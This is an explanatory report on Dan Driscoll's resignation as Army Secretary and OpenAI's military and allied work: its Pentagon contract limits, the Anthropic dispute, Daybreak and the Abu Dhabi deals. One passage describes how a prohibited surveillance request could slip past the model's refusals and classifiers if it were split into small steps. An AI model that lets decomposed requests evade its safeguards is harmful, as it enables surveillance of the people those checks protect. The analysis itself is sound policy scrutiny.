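More of Driscoll's allies left in the meantime or had already gone. Hegseth fired General David Hodne, who led the new Transformation and Training Command, at about the same time as George. Defense One also listed George's deputy, General Mingus, and General Donahue among the reformers whom Hegseth had pushed out or removed. After Donahue left, both generals who had gone to Kyiv with Driscoll had lost their posts, as had Butler. All three were close to Driscoll in his work on the Army, so although their removals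 look like a purge of his negotiating team, they may have had nothing to do with the trip.

Hegseth and Driscoll seem to have spoken little by this point. Bowman had heard that Driscoll was in Germany when he learned, without warning, that the Pentagon would withdraw some American troops from the country. If the account is right, it is remarkable that the civilian head of the Army had not been told.

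### The appeal to Trump

There were signs over the summer that Driscoll was preparing to leave. He and his family moved out of the Army Secretary's official residence, according to the Wall Street Journal, which reported in August that he was expected to go by the end of the year. He still had the president's favour, at least in public. In July Trump praised him at a defence conference in Pennsylvania, saying he had a "beautiful smile but he's actually a killer".

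In the last full week of August, Driscoll went to the White House and told Trump he intended to resign. Four people familiar with the conversation told The Atlantic that he had also complained about Hegseth. One said Trump was surprised to hear how many generals and other senior officers Hegseth had fired, pushed out or passed over. ABC News' *Army secretary frequently warned White House about Hegseth before his departure* (2026) cites two sources who gave a similar account and others who said Driscoll had already warned Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, about the firings.

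According to a person close to Driscoll who spoke to NPR, Driscoll also told Trump that the United States was losing its war with Iran, that the fighting had drastically reduced the stock of missiles, and that Hegseth was making it hard to get the Pentagon's budget through.

Trump asked Driscoll to stay at least until the midterm elections in November, according to people who spoke to the Washington Post. Raw Story's *Trump quietly begged Army secretary to stay through midterms* (2026) reported that a White House spokesperson disputed their account of the conversation. But an unnamed White House official told Axios that Driscoll had been asked to stay until after the elections and had said it was time to go. The request is therefore fairly well supported. What Driscoll said about Hegseth is less well supported, though *Army Secretary to Step Down After Months of Tension With Hegseth* (Gould,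 2026) reported that an unnamed Army official confirmed the two had discussed "the current state of the Army".

The number of outlets that carried this story makes it look better sourced than it is. Defense One quoted a source who said that Hegseth was blocking the Army's transformation "specifically by firing the generals who were responsible". According to Weber's (2026) *Army secretary resigns amid clashes with Hegseth*, CNN and The Atlantic printed nearly the same sentence. The Washington Examiner's *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns after monthslong rift with Hegseth* took an almost identical explanation from Fox News. One person probably sent the same statement to several reporters. The statement may well be true, but it reads like the explanation Driscoll's camp wanted people to hear.

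### The Pentagon's reply

Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, called the idea that Hegseth was holding back modernization "a total fabrication" and said of the upheaval, "This is what reform looks like," according to The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Secret Plea to Resigning Army Boss Is Leaked*. He declined to say whether Hegseth had pushed Driscoll out. Parnell was not neutral, since Gould had reported the week before that Hegseth wanted him to be the next Army Secretary.

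His denial would be more convincing if he had explained why so many generals had to go. New leaders may have good reasons to replace officers they think are wrong for the job, and "reform" could mean that. But without a stated reason for each removal, outsiders cannot tell whether it was motivated by reform or by a grudge.

The White House did not publicly take sides. In confirming the resignation, spokeswoman Anna Kelly said Driscoll had been "highly effective in advancing President Trump's agenda" and praised his help with the Ukraine talks, according to CBS News' *Army Secretary Dan Driscoll resigns after friction with Hegseth*. She also told ABC News that Trump had "complete trust in Secretary Hegseth".

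### The resignation

Driscoll submitted his resignation on Monday, August 31, 2026. ABC News dated it a week earlier, probably because he had already told Trump he planned to resign. Late on Tuesday he announced on X that Wednesday, September 2, would be his last full day. The White House gave Thursday as his last day, which is consistent if he formally left office then. On September 3 Trump named Adam Telle, the assistant secretary in charge of the Army's civil works, as acting Army Secretary, according to CFJC Today's *Trump names Adam Telle as acting Army secretary* (2026).

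Driscoll's farewell post included none of the complaints he had reportedly taken to the president. He called serving under Trump and Hegseth "the honor of a lifetime" and credited soldiers, their families and civilian staff with helping to modernize the Army. He also wrote that such progress would have been impossible "without the support of Secretary Hegseth", according to *Driscoll offers no reason for his exit as Army secretary* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026).

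Departing officials often thank bosses they dislike, so the compliment is weak evidence that the two got on. Still, Driscoll said nothing else directly about Hegseth's part in the reforms when he left, and the compliment contradicts what his allies were telling reporters. The parts of his November statement that news outlets quoted are about his new work at OpenAI, not the Pentagon.

### Which explanation fits best?

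Of the explanations for Driscoll's departure, the removal of senior officers has the most evidence. The removals happened, Driscoll reportedly fought several of them individually, and nearly every account of his last meeting with Trump mentions them. A former national security official from Trump's first term described the resignation as "Driscoll finally pulling the plug on trying to work with Hegseth" in the Washington Examiner's *Driscoll’s resignation further intensifies questions surrounding Hegseth*.

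A series of defeats explains Driscoll's resignation at the end of August better than any single firing does. Bowman thought that George's removal was the last straw, but Driscoll stayed for five months after it. The pressure increased again in late summer. A US official told the Washington Post that in recent weeks Hegseth had removed seven of the 18 one-star Army generals due for promotion to major general, and the New York Times reported that he was blocking four more officers from becoming generals at all. LaNeve had also just ended the special role of the drone battalion that Driscoll had championed. In the week Driscoll resigned, lawmakers from both parties wrote to him and LaNeve with "deep concerns" about that decision.

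Frustration over modernization probably contributed too, but it is hard to separate from the firings, because Driscoll reportedly complained that Hegseth had removed the people doing the work. Hegseth had ordered much of the reform himself in 2025 and did not publicly question parts of it until May 2026. Driscoll was still able to make changes in July, when he signed his directive on commercial software. He might have put up with the setbacks if he had kept his generals.

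The rivalry explains Hegseth's behaviour better than Driscoll's. If Driscoll hoped to become Secretary of Defense, he had good reason to stay at the Pentagon, especially when the president was asking him to. He may have decided he no longer had a chance. The New York Times said people had seen him as a possible replacement for Hegseth "until recently", but nobody has reported that this was why he quit.

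Little evidence suggests that he left because diplomacy had stalled. The Ukraine talks had not produced a peace agreement, but the reported attempt to remove him from them had happened almost nine months earlier, and published accounts of his meeting with Trump do not mention Ukraine among his complaints. His reported criticism of the Iran war could have mattered more, but that report comes from a single source.

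He may also have wanted to do something else. Two people told the Washington Post that he hoped to work on a Vance presidential campaign in 2028, and Vance's spokesman declined to comment. Coverage of the resignation does not seem to have mentioned OpenAI, and it is not publicly known when he and the company first discussed a job. If they did so while he was still in office, that might have made it easier to leave, but there is no evidence of this.

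## What does OpenAI do for the US military, and within what limits?

OpenAI was already working for the Pentagon when it hired Driscoll. It provides a version of ChatGPT for unclassified office work and models for classified networks, and its contract provides for engineers to help military staff use them. OpenAI says it forbids the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language it has published is narrower, because much of it forbids only what the law or Pentagon policy already restricts. The exception is the ban on surveillance of Americans, which OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened within days of signing.

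### From a ban to a contract

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited customers from using its products for "military and warfare". That month the company removed this general ban, but it still prohibited customers from developing weapons or hurting people. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* describes the new policy as allowing military applications. OpenAI was by then helping the Pentagon's DARPA with cyber defence, which was hard to reconcile with a blanket ban.

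In December 2024 OpenAI moved closer to combat by announcing a partnership with Anduril to improve defences against drones. Its models would help operators interpret sensor data quickly when drones attacked American forces. The companies presented this as defensive work that protects soldiers. That description is fair but incomplete, because recognising an incoming drone is also part of deciding what to shoot down. A year earlier, OpenAI's policy would have prohibited this work.

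On June 16, 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government, and the Pentagon announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon initially committed only $2 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI bags $200M Pentagon contract to explore defense industry AI applications* (2025). The money was for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains", meaning combat and administration. Kundu's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* gives the contract's length as one year, but Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) gives two. By mid-July, the Pentagon had also chosen Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI for similar work, as Albon reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (2025).

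The four companies agreed to advise the Pentagon as well as sell it software. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under all four contracts, officials may brief the companies on military missions, threats and plans for adopting AI. The companies brief officials on what their models can do, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. They also forecast the risks of their future models.

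Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She is right, but the Pentagon could hardly learn about unreleased models without asking the people who build them, so someone independent would have to check what the companies report. OpenAI had a formal way to influence the Pentagon's thinking on AI well over a year before it hired Driscoll.

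### ChatGPT for ordinary staff

Most Pentagon employees had to wait longer for ChatGPT, until August 31, 2026. OpenAI had announced in February that it would add ChatGPT to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil site. In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) reported that the launch was then a few weeks away. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) says the product, ChatGPT Mil, is for document-heavy work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. Staff can upload files, organise work into projects and build custom chatbots for repeated tasks, such as filling in travel forms. They may enter sensitive information but nothing classified.

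There seems to be no public count of how many people use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. In February, OpenAI described the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel", but that is roughly the number of people with access. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million users in July, but ChatGPT was not yet available on the platform.

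OpenAI's military revenue is also hard to establish. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*, found a $3.5 million contract with the military's cyberwarfare command and called it the company's largest public payout from the federal government. That is less than 2 percent of the $200 million ceiling. Sales through cloud companies or under classified contracts could be much larger without appearing in public records. OpenAI has also announced that every verified US government body can get some of its advanced cyber-defence tools at half the commercial price, which would keep revenue down for now.

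### How the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic broke down

OpenAI's most important military agreement followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models and held one of the four contracts from 2025. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend Anthropic's work to classified networks and use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026). The company argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights.

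Neither side gave way, and in March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. He also ordered military contractors to stop doing business with the company, and Trump banned it across the government. The Pentagon could have bought from another supplier if it disliked Anthropic's terms, but Hegseth's order went much further by threatening Anthropic's business with other companies.

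The courts have since disagreed about whether this was legal. Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and on August 27 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the one made under one of them, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views, and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company after calling it a danger.

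On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. The majority accepted Hegseth's fear that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down in the middle of an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicted that the court would agree to do so, but it had apparently not decided by November 20.

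Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. OpenAI gained a place on the classified networks, and other firms soon joined it. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven firms, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, DW reported. A Pentagon statement reposted on Campfyre lists an eighth, Oracle. Anthropic was not among them. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept, US Central Command still used Anthropic's Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban.

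### The February agreement

OpenAI and the Pentagon reached their classified-network agreement on February 27, 2026. Altman has called it "definitely rushed". OpenAI defended it the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which includes several paragraphs of the contract but not the whole text. OpenAI wrote that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and had told the government it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

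The contract begins with a broad permission, under which the Pentagon may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". The clauses behind OpenAI's three use limits then narrow it:

- On surveillance, the original clause ruled out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". It tied this to existing law, including the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the main statutes on intelligence gathering.
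- On weapons, the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" in cases where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".
- On automated decisions, the system will not "assume other high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same rules.

A separate clause bars police work inside the United States, except where the Posse Comitatus Act and other laws allow it. The Act restricts the use of troops as police.

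The weapons clause is much narrower than OpenAI's summary of it, "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", because it applies only where another rule already requires human control. The main such rule is Directive 3000.09, a January 2023 Pentagon policy that the contract cites. It requires testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not ban autonomous weapons. If Pentagon policy lets a weapon choose targets without a person approving each one, this clause alone would not stop OpenAI's models from directing it. The clause on automated decisions has the same weakness, since it covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

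After widespread criticism of the surveillance clause, Altman said that OpenAI was working with the Pentagon to make its principles "very clear", as The Intercept (2026) reported. On March 2, OpenAI published an amendment under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The ban covers personal data that the government buys. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

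It is less clear what that assurance means for Cyber Command, which, according to Poulson, already had its own contract with OpenAI. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, but the same officer has traditionally led it and the NSA.

### How OpenAI says it enforces the limits

OpenAI says it relies on more than contract wording. Its most concrete safeguard is to run its models only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as the computer inside a drone. A drone that loses its connection therefore cannot use an OpenAI model to find a target. OpenAI concludes that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on board.

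That is a good argument in the case of a small drone flying through radio jamming. It is weaker for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud. It doesn't apply to an analyst who uses the model to draw up a list of targets for people to attack.

OpenAI also keeps control of what it calls its safety stack, the training and filters that make a model refuse some requests. The filters include classifiers, programs that scan for signs of forbidden use. OpenAI says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its lines. But on a classified network, only people with security clearances can examine what a classifier flags. In principles published in July, OpenAI acknowledged that its view of highly sensitive settings may be limited.

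The company's own cleared staff are meant to help with this. Engineers work with the government on site, and OpenAI says that cleared safety researchers are "in the loop", but it doesn't explain how much they see or whether they can stop anything. Contract papers obtained by The Intercept describe the engineers' job as helping government employees install and use the system. They may work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. The engineers might well notice misuse, but their main job is to make the product useful to the customer.

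A section of those papers called "System Oversight" could answer some of these questions, but the government redacted all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the papers it received on Google and xAI. It was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, so it is too early to conclude that OpenAI got better terms.

The papers also set off a dispute about how often the military's version of the model may refuse requests. One document, an updated version of the contract, called for a model with "minimal refusal rates", Biddle reported. OpenAI said this was an early draft and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove the phrase. Biddle's request had covered only final contracts, and none of the documents he received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept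 had contacted OpenAI.

It is unclear which version OpenAI and the Pentagon signed. But OpenAI confirms that the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse requests, which matters because OpenAI's safety stack is supposed to check the Pentagon's requests.

OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. It would presumably hesitate to do so unless the breach were serious, especially after what happened to Anthropic for refusing terms in the first place.

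### Limits that depend on the law

Critics object that limits tied to "lawful" use bind the Pentagon only as far as the law does. Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* contrasts these limits with the outright bans Anthropic wanted, which would apply even to uses the government considered legal. The objection is strongest where the contract depends on the Pentagon's own rules, such as Directive 3000.09, because the Pentagon could loosen them.

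OpenAI says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so its models must meet those standards even if the government later relaxes them. The published clauses clearly support this only for Directive 3000.09, which they cite by date. They cite the surveillance laws by title, such as the National Security Act of 1947, and the year in a title does not specify which version of the law applies. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle the question, but based on the published text, a government lawyer could argue that whatever law is in force at the time applies.

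OpenAI also says that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses AI, and many people would be uneasy if a software company could veto military operations. The company says it supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Congress may take years to pass it. Until then, the executive branch will largely interpret its own limits.

### An example: bought data on Americans

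Suppose a Pentagon analyst buys a year of phone-location records from a data broker, then asks OpenAI's model to list everyone who attended three protests and work out where they live.

The broad permission for lawful purposes probably does not rule this out. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that US law allows government authorities to buy such data, and that letting AI analyse huge amounts of it could amount to mass surveillance. The request might break another law if, for example, its purpose was to punish people for protesting, but the analyst could give a more acceptable purpose, such as protecting a nearby base.

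Under the original wording of February 27, the analyst would then have to show that the search was not "unconstrained monitoring" of "private information", and could argue that it was limited to three events and that data anyone can buy is not private. The contract also referred to Pentagon directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose for handling private information in intelligence work. An analyst who suspected a foreign government of organising the protests might claim such a purpose. The original wording could therefore well have allowed the request.

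The amendment forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and specifically includes "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Compiling a list of protesters and their homes is plainly deliberate, so the contract now forbids it even if buying the data was legal. On this point, OpenAI now has a ban close to the one Anthropic sought.

A less blatant request is harder to judge. Suppose the analyst is looking for foreign spies and asks the model which phones travelled between an embassy and American military bases. The model would have to search the movements of a great many Americans to answer. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the Americans are not the target and that any monitoring of them is incidental, not deliberate. That argument might succeed, because the published text defines neither "deliberate" nor "surveillance".

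The limits also depend on the model or an OpenAI engineer recognizing a prohibited request. The model might refuse to make a list of protesters if the analyst describes the task openly. It would be less likely to refuse if the analyst split the work into small steps, first grouping coordinates and then matching the groups to addresses. A file of device numbers does not show whose phones they are or how the Pentagon got the data. OpenAI would then depend on its engineers happening to know what the unit was doing.

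### The July 2026 principles

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI published principles for its work with governments on national security and law enforcement. The principles apply to both existing Pentagon work and future deals, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The company consulted its staff and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to help run the process.

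OpenAI forbids broadly the same uses as in February, and now also forbids uses that evade the law or official oversight. Some of the definitions are more detailed than those in the published contract. OpenAI will not support using AI within a country to retaliate against people for exercising their legal rights, or to infer sensitive traits about identifiable people in order to disadvantage them. The rule against retaliation would prohibit an attempt to punish the protesters in the example, whatever the source of the data. OpenAI also will not support systems that automatically decide whether a person meets the legal standard for arrest or detention.

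On weapons, the principles are more permissive than OpenAI's February statements. They require "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but a person does not have to approve every action. People may instead decide in advance what type of target a system can attack, where and for how long. The principles apply "heightened scrutiny" to work on targeting, but they do not prohibit it or offensive military operations.

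In February, OpenAI said its Pentagon deal would not allow its models to power autonomous weapons. Under the July principles, a weapon that picks its own targets within limits set by a commander might be acceptable. OpenAI says the contract's restrictions are consistent with the principles. That can be true if the contract is stricter, but then the principles are a better guide to what the company might accept in its next contract.

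The Pentagon is not a party to the principles, so they bind only OpenAI, and only for as long as the company keeps them. OpenAI's old ban on military use was the same kind of rule, and the company dropped it on its own in 2024. By contrast, a contract term binds both sides, neither can rewrite it alone, and a breach gives the other side grounds to object or leave. The principles still have some force, because employees and critics can hold OpenAI to them, and its negotiators can ask for the same limits in future contracts.

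OpenAI plans to apply the principles case by case and build up precedents, which it compares to the common law. Courts usually publish their decisions, but OpenAI has promised only to share its precedents internally, as far as the law and security rules allow. Outsiders may learn of changes to the principles without seeing the cases that led to them.

In August OpenAI offered $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products to the public bodies that oversee national security work. It also stated in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) that it does not oversee the government and should not. That is sensible, but it leaves inspectors, courts and Congress to find out whether the Pentagon respects the use limits, and they may have little information. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has found that the use of AI in warfare is subject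 to "minimal transparency".

### What Driscoll could change

Driscoll cannot change the February agreement by himself. Any amendment needs the consent of both OpenAI and the Pentagon. He has left the Pentagon and has no known authority to sign for OpenAI. He also has no power over the laws and directives that most of the agreement's clauses depend on.

Driscoll could have more influence on what OpenAI offers or accepts next. "Appropriate human judgment" has no fixed meaning, and the company will have to decide what the phrase requires in practice. If a headquarters wanted a model to suggest several hundred targets a day, Driscoll, who knows how Army staffs work, could tell OpenAI whether officers would check each suggestion or just approve them all. He could use that knowledge to argue for stricter or looser terms.

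His record gives some reason to expect the latter, since as Army Secretary he usually favoured getting new tools to soldiers early and fixing them later. But he was then responsible for an army that needed equipment, and he may see the risks differently at a company that would be blamed for any failures. OpenAI has not said whether he will help review particular deals under the principles.

Driscoll could also help informally, for example by teaching OpenAI's engineers to recognise forbidden requests phrased in military jargon. In March OpenAI said that the Pentagon planned a working group with AI companies and cloud providers on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. Driscoll could prepare the company's position for those meetings even if ethics law barred him from attending.

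## What is OpenAI offering US allies?

OpenAI's main offer to allied governments is Daybreak, a cyber-defence programme that NATO, Ukraine and several European agencies already use. A separate scheme, OpenAI for Countries, helps governments build data centres and use ChatGPT in public services. OpenAI said that Driscoll's appointment builds on Daybreak, so he will probably promote that first, within whatever limits US ethics law sets on helping foreign governments.

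### How Daybreak works

OpenAI launched Daybreak on May 11, 2026, as a competitor to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, according to Tech Edition's *OpenAI launches Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to rival Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*. Both programmes give selected organisations powerful AI models to find and repair flaws in software. A model that can find a flaw can often work out how to exploit it too, so OpenAI checks users' identities before giving them the stronger tools.

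OpenAI offers two levels of access. Daybreak Blue uses its ordinary models for common defensive work, such as reviewing code. Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised models for more sensitive jobs. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, verified defenders get more permissive tools in return for stricter identity checks, limits on what they may do and closer oversight. They also get Codex Security, a product that looks for flaws, tests whether they are real and helps prepare repairs.

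Defence and law enforcement bodies were among the 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces using Daybreak by September, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and other large technology companies have joined as partners, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. Partners can build OpenAI's models into their own security products or use them on a customer's behalf, so an allied ministry might use Daybreak through a company it already pays.

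On September 3 OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wants defenders to use within six months. American water systems, power grids, local governments and small banks come first. OpenAI said it intended to extend the offer to partner countries "in the coming weeks", but did not say how much of the money they would get. Much of the $1 billion is access to OpenAI's own products, so the offer may cost the company well under that amount.

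OpenAI's published results so far come mainly from open-source software, which anyone may use and which small teams often maintain. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits have been examining 65 such projects. They have reported 1,885 possible flaws, some of them still unconfirmed, and written 661 fixes. The projects' maintainers have accepted 458 of those fixes, which is the most informative figure because it reflects the judgment of people outside OpenAI.

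### NATO, Europe and Ukraine

OpenAI described its work with NATO in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* on November 17, two weeks after announcing Driscoll's appointment. NATO's Communications and Information Agency, which runs much of the alliance's technology, gives NATO's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models. Those institutions don't include the armed forces of the member states, which buy their own software.

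NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text, often short words or parts of longer ones) a month, counting both what the models read and what they write. This is heavy use, but it is a poor measure of results because a model searching for flaws may read the same files many times. OpenAI did not specify the period the figure covers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026), and there seems to be no public count of the flaws NATO has found.

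NATO staff have also used Daybreak for more than repairing software. From November 2 to 6, participants in Crossed Swords, an exercise in Tallinn, used it to build and test AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) for cyber operations, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). Tucker (2026) reported in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that OpenAI helped. The organisers emphasised human oversight. OpenAI presents Daybreak as a defensive programme, but the distinction between defence and attack is hard to maintain in Crossed Swords, which has traditionally trained people to do both.

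The best evidence that the tools work comes from Europe's civilian agencies. Zorz (2026), in *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, reported three cases:

- ENISA, the European Union's cyber agency, used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use. Fixes are out for all four.
- ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that responds to attacks on EU institutions, reviewed 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95 percent of them.
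- Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. Its researchers directed the work and checked the findings on real systems, and MikroTik released fixes.

The 95 percent figure is impressive, since false alarms are a common complaint about automated security tools. But ENISA and CERT-EU used models from several companies, so OpenAI can claim only part of the credit. They also tested source code, not running systems, so it is unclear how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. The Polish case is smaller but more convincing, because CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stop the attacks it had seen.

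France's cyber agency and a national agency in Germany also have access. On September 23, OpenAI offered Ukraine access solely for defending civilian infrastructure. Ukraine's response team handled nearly 6,000 cyber incidents in 2025, including attacks on hospitals and the energy sector, according to OpenAI. Sasha Baker announced the offer for the company with Ukraine's consul general in San Francisco. Baker also spoke for OpenAI about the NATO work, so Driscoll is joining an effort that already has a senior public representative. He knows many of the officials involved, though some of them probably disliked the peace plan he took to Kyiv.

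### OpenAI for Countries and the Abu Dhabi deals

OpenAI for Countries predates Daybreak and has little to do with defence. OpenAI announced it in May 2025 as part of Stargate, its large-scale data-centre project. Partner countries would get data centres on their territory, versions of ChatGPT adapted for their citizens, and funds for local start-ups. OpenAI and the partner government would share the cost, and OpenAI would also expect the partner to invest in the wider Stargate project, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*.

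George Osborne, a former British finance minister, now leads the scheme. In *Ending the capability overhang*, OpenAI lists newer offers in education, health, disaster relief and cybersecurity, so the scheme now overlaps with Daybreak. OpenAI has not explained how Osborne and Driscoll will divide the work with allied governments.

OpenAI's newest large agreements are in Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Altman was there to sign four of them on November 2, the day OpenAI announced Driscoll's appointment. They range from government permits to the investments of Mubadala, a state investment fund (Stanciuc, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, 2026). The state oil company, ADNOC, signed a multi-year deal with OpenAI and the local AI company G42, and says it will be the first energy company to use Frontier, OpenAI's product for running AI agents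 (Stanciuc, *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents*, 2026).

The prices of these agreements don't seem to be public, and none of the agreements appears to be military. The larger sums may be investments in OpenAI. Funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to take part in a new OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026).

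### What "democratic AI" means

OpenAI uses "democratic AI" in two senses, and the difference matters most in a country like the UAE.

One sense concerns how AI affects power. When it launched OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI gave examples of principles that it argued discourage the concentration of power: people should be free to choose how they use and direct AI, governments should not use it to amass control, and companies should compete in a free market.

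In the other sense, an American model is democratic because of who built it and under whose laws. In *Ideas to power democratic AI* (2025), OpenAI described America as advancing democratic AI in competition with China and its "autocratic version of AI". The company also wrote, in its approach to security for partner countries, that working closely with the US government is the best way to advance democratic AI.

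OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for governing the most capable models, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, deals almost entirely with American institutions. The company set out its three parts in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026): a national framework based on state safety laws, a stronger federal centre for AI safety, and a wider government plan for threats to national security and public safety. The state laws include those of California and New York, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI a markup*. Congress could make this framework democratic for Americans, but voters in Poland or Australia would have no say in it, even if their country's cyber agency relied on the models it governs.

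### A partner that is not a democracy

The UAE is a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. It has no political parties, and its national assembly can advise the rulers but not overrule them. When Altman visited, he met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, who also chairs the emirate's Executive Council, as Gnana (2026) reported in *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*.

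The Abu Dhabi agreements fit the term "democratic AI" if it means AI from America and its partners, but it is hard to see how they fit if it means AI that keeps governments from amassing control. The customers are government offices, the state oil company and the state investment fund, and no elected body can check how they use what they buy. In August OpenAI wrote that government use of AI should be "traceable and legible to authorized oversight", but in Abu Dhabi the people who authorise oversight are the same people it is supposed to check.

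OpenAI's July principles help less in the UAE than they would elsewhere, because their rule against retaliation covers only people who exercise legal rights. UAE law makes much criticism of the government a crime.

OpenAI argues that working with such governments is better than the alternative. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said in 2025 that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that there was "a window" to influence that choice. A government that cannot buy from OpenAI may well buy from a Chinese company, whose models could come with fewer restrictions and closer ties to Beijing. OpenAI can at least refuse some uses and withdraw if a partner abuses the technology. The uses announced in Abu Dhabi are also fairly harmless, since faster permits do not by themselves make a government more repressive.

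Critics say the phrase is largely a sales pitch. Tech Report's *OpenAI's New Push for Democratic AI* asked whether it was a "marketing gimmick", and Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that foreign expansion would be one key to making OpenAI's huge investments pay off. The argument about China could still be right, but a commercial motive makes OpenAI's promise to walk away less convincing, particularly if Gulf funds become important investors.

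Competition with China is a reasonable argument for selling to Abu Dhabi, but it does not make the result democratic. *Why Abu Dhabi's AI deals have global implications* (2026), an editorial in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, welcomed the agreements and praised the emirate's "reliable government". That phrase describes what OpenAI is supporting there more accurately than "democratic" does.

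### Dependence on an American supplier

European governments are already democracies, so their doubts are more practical. An agency that builds its defences around Daybreak depends on OpenAI to keep the service running, keep the price tolerable and keep approving the agency's staff. A local data centre may protect the country's data, but the model would still belong to OpenAI.

One of the five pillars of OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Action Plan* is "preserving visibility and control in deployment". OpenAI needs that visibility to catch users who turn its tools to crime, but an allied agency's requests to Daybreak could also show OpenAI which of the agency's systems have unfixed flaws. That information would be especially useful to a foreign intelligence service. Allies already share a good deal with the United States, but usually under agreements between governments rather than a company's terms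 of service.

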